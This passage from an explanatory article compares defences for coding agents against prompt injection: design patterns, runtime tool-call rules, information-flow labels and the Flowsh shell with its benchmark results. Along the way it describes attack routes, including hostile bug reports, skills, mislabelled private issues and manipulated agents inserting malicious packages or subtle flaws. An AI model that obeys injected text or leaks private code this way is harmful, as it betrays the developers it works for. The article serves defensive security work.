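| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only by reference | Change the values a second model extracts |
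| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before reading, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes text, such as the user's prompt, once the agent has used it | Influence the steps before the deletion |

The patterns work best for agents with a narrow job. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer for a coding agent, a second model converts outside documentation into a strict description of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive this conversion, but the agent loses the explanations and code examples, which are often why a developer opens the documentation.

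Another option is runtime rules, which check the sequence of tool calls instead of labelling the data. For example, Invariant Labs' rule allows an agent to use only one repository per session. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes two other systems: AgentSpec, which enforces rules that users write, and Progent, which limits individual tool calls and can have a model draft the limits from the user's request. A rule against posting publicly after reading both a public issue and a private file would have blocked the comment in the worked example.

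Such rules are easier to add to an existing agent, but they can act only on what they monitor. If a script copied a private file into an ordinary-looking folder yesterday, a rule that monitors calls to the private repository won't be triggered when the agent opens the copy today. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) mentions a similar limit in ChainCaps, a system that restricts where data may go as tools pass it along. Its developers claim protection only for data movements that pass through its proxy. Costa and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in policies that use both the labels and the history of actions.

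### Labels for shell commands

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are difficult to label because one command can start other programs and open files that it never names. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, address this with a shell that watches what each command does:

1. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox and gives it the agent's current label.
2. A monitor records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every site it contacts. Flowsh adds their labels to the command's own.
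3. Before a network request leaves, the proxy checks whether data with that label may go to that site.
4. Flowsh holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows or the user approves.
5. It stores the label with each changed file, so a later session inherits it.

The last step helps with memory files, because a note an agent saved from a web page is still untrusted in the next session. But Flowsh gives each file a single label, so one such note makes the whole memory file untrusted.

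Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and on 17 tasks of their own that involved email, documents and GitHub issues. They also ran 19 attacks based on those 17 tasks. So that the model's training couldn't help it resist the attacks, they assumed an attacker controlled everything the model did after it read the hostile text. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve exceptions.

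| Protection | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Own tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 77.9% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 64.8% | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 2.2% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels without monitoring of commands | 21.3% | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 61.8% | 58.8% | 0% |

Flowsh completed the most work of the three options that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox completed more, but let through 3 of 39 attacks. Some companies would accept that risk, particularly since a real attacker would also have to get past the model's own resistance to attacks.

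On the researchers' own tasks, Flowsh failed only when a task needed both untrusted and private data. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that needed untrusted and private data. With a person to approve exceptions, it completed 21 of 27, with about two and a half approval requests per completed task. Information-flow control therefore doesn't make it safe to automate tasks that need all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but it restricts only those tasks, whereas removing a tool would also affect others.

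Flowsh also asked for approval far less often. On Terminal-Bench it made 0.4 requests per completed task, compared with 9.7 when the lax sandbox had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee. This test favoured Flowsh, because the researchers labelled all the Terminal-Bench files as public, which left few secrets to protect. On the researchers' own tasks the figures were 1.2 and 6.7, which is probably closer to what a developer with private code would see.

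The approver in these tests was also perfect, whereas most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Fewer requests should help people pay attention, and Flowsh's first request concerned the attack in 39 of 45 attacked runs. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether real users make better decisions with Flowsh.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) criticises earlier tracking methods as too slow for agents that must respond quickly. Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per command, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the lax sandbox, and tasks took 17% to 34% longer overall. A developer waiting for a test suite might not notice the delay. Flowsh also ends every program when its command finishes, so it failed some tasks that needed a server running in the background.

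### When one line taints the session

A single untrusted sentence can restrict everything an agent does afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a session's label can quickly become too restrictive, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking achieves nothing. Coding sessions are especially prone to this because many start with a bug report written by someone else.

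The usual response is to track data more precisely, and Flowsh's results support this. The agent completed 21.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks when all command output was treated as untrusted and private, and 61.8% when Flowsh recorded what each command had opened. CaMeL and FIDES gain precision by hiding outside text from the planning model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much each input influenced a result. These would reduce false alarms, but a policy based on an estimate can be wrong, so labels would lose the certainty that was the main reason to prefer them to a classifier.

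Flowsh gives each website one label, so it can't distinguish a maintainer's page on GitHub from a stranger's. A developer can start a new session with an empty context window, but anything saved from the old session should keep its label.

### Acting on what the agent has just read

Much of software development is reading something and then doing what it suggests. An agent reads an error message and edits the line it refers to, or follows the installation steps in a project's documentation. A policy that forbids untrusted text from influencing any action would block most of this work.

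It helps to separate making a change from releasing it. Flowsh lets untrusted text influence files in the project folder but not protected files such as Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves or publishes code. An agent could therefore read issue 412, edit the export function and run the tests without interruption. On a public project, it could also open a pull request, since it would have nothing private to reveal. On a private project, the system might require approval before the agent sent anything out. This suits many teams because someone already reviews their pull requests.

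*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes giving more trust to signed sources, such as API documentation from an authenticated maintainer. A signature would justify a narrower restriction, but it wouldn't show that the maintainer's instructions were safe.

Skills are harder to label. If the agent labels an installed skill as trusted, the label checks may allow the agent to follow any malicious instruction in it. If the agent labels the skill as untrusted, every session that uses it starts out restricted. That restriction is workable for skills that never need to send private data. A skill for formatting spreadsheets could run under an untrusted label, and the check would stop it only if it tried to upload a spreadsheet.

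### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone has to decide what counts as trusted, private or consequential. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that CaMeL's users must write and maintain security policies. Willison welcomes the system overall but is nervous about requiring ordinary users to think about policies, because he struggles with them himself.

Vendors can do much of this work in advance. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for enforcing policies on some of that server's tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. For servers that don't provide labels, Microsoft suggests guessing them cautiously from each tool's description of itself, such as whether it only reads data. This is convenient,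 but a malicious server could describe its tools falsely.

Default labels can also be wrong in ways that users won't notice. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted. If a company copies customers' complaints into a private issue tracker, a hostile complaint would be labelled trusted too. Label checks can't detect this mistake, so under the policy in the worked example, the agent could publish private code on the customer's instructions. Similarly, Kim and colleagues labelled package registries as trusted in their tests, although attackers have published malicious versions of Nx and other packages through npm.

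### Misleading text that breaks no rule

An attacker can sometimes do harm using only permitted actions. In the plan-then-execute pattern, a hostile calendar entry can change the content of an email, though not its recipient. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the second model to return an empty summary, which would misinform the user even though every tool call was permitted.

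For coding agents, the equivalent is bad code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a manipulated agent can add a malicious package to a program's imports, and the developer may then install it when the program fails to run. The agent could also write a subtle security flaw into an otherwise correct fix. Both are ordinary edits to files that the agent is supposed to change.

Stricter policies can reduce this risk by requiring both the content of an action and the decision to take it to be trusted, but an agent could then hardly use a bug report. A more practical measure is to keep the untrusted label on the edited files, as Flowsh does, and block their release until a person has reviewed them. The reviewer would know from the label that a stranger may have influenced the code, but would still have to find the flaw.
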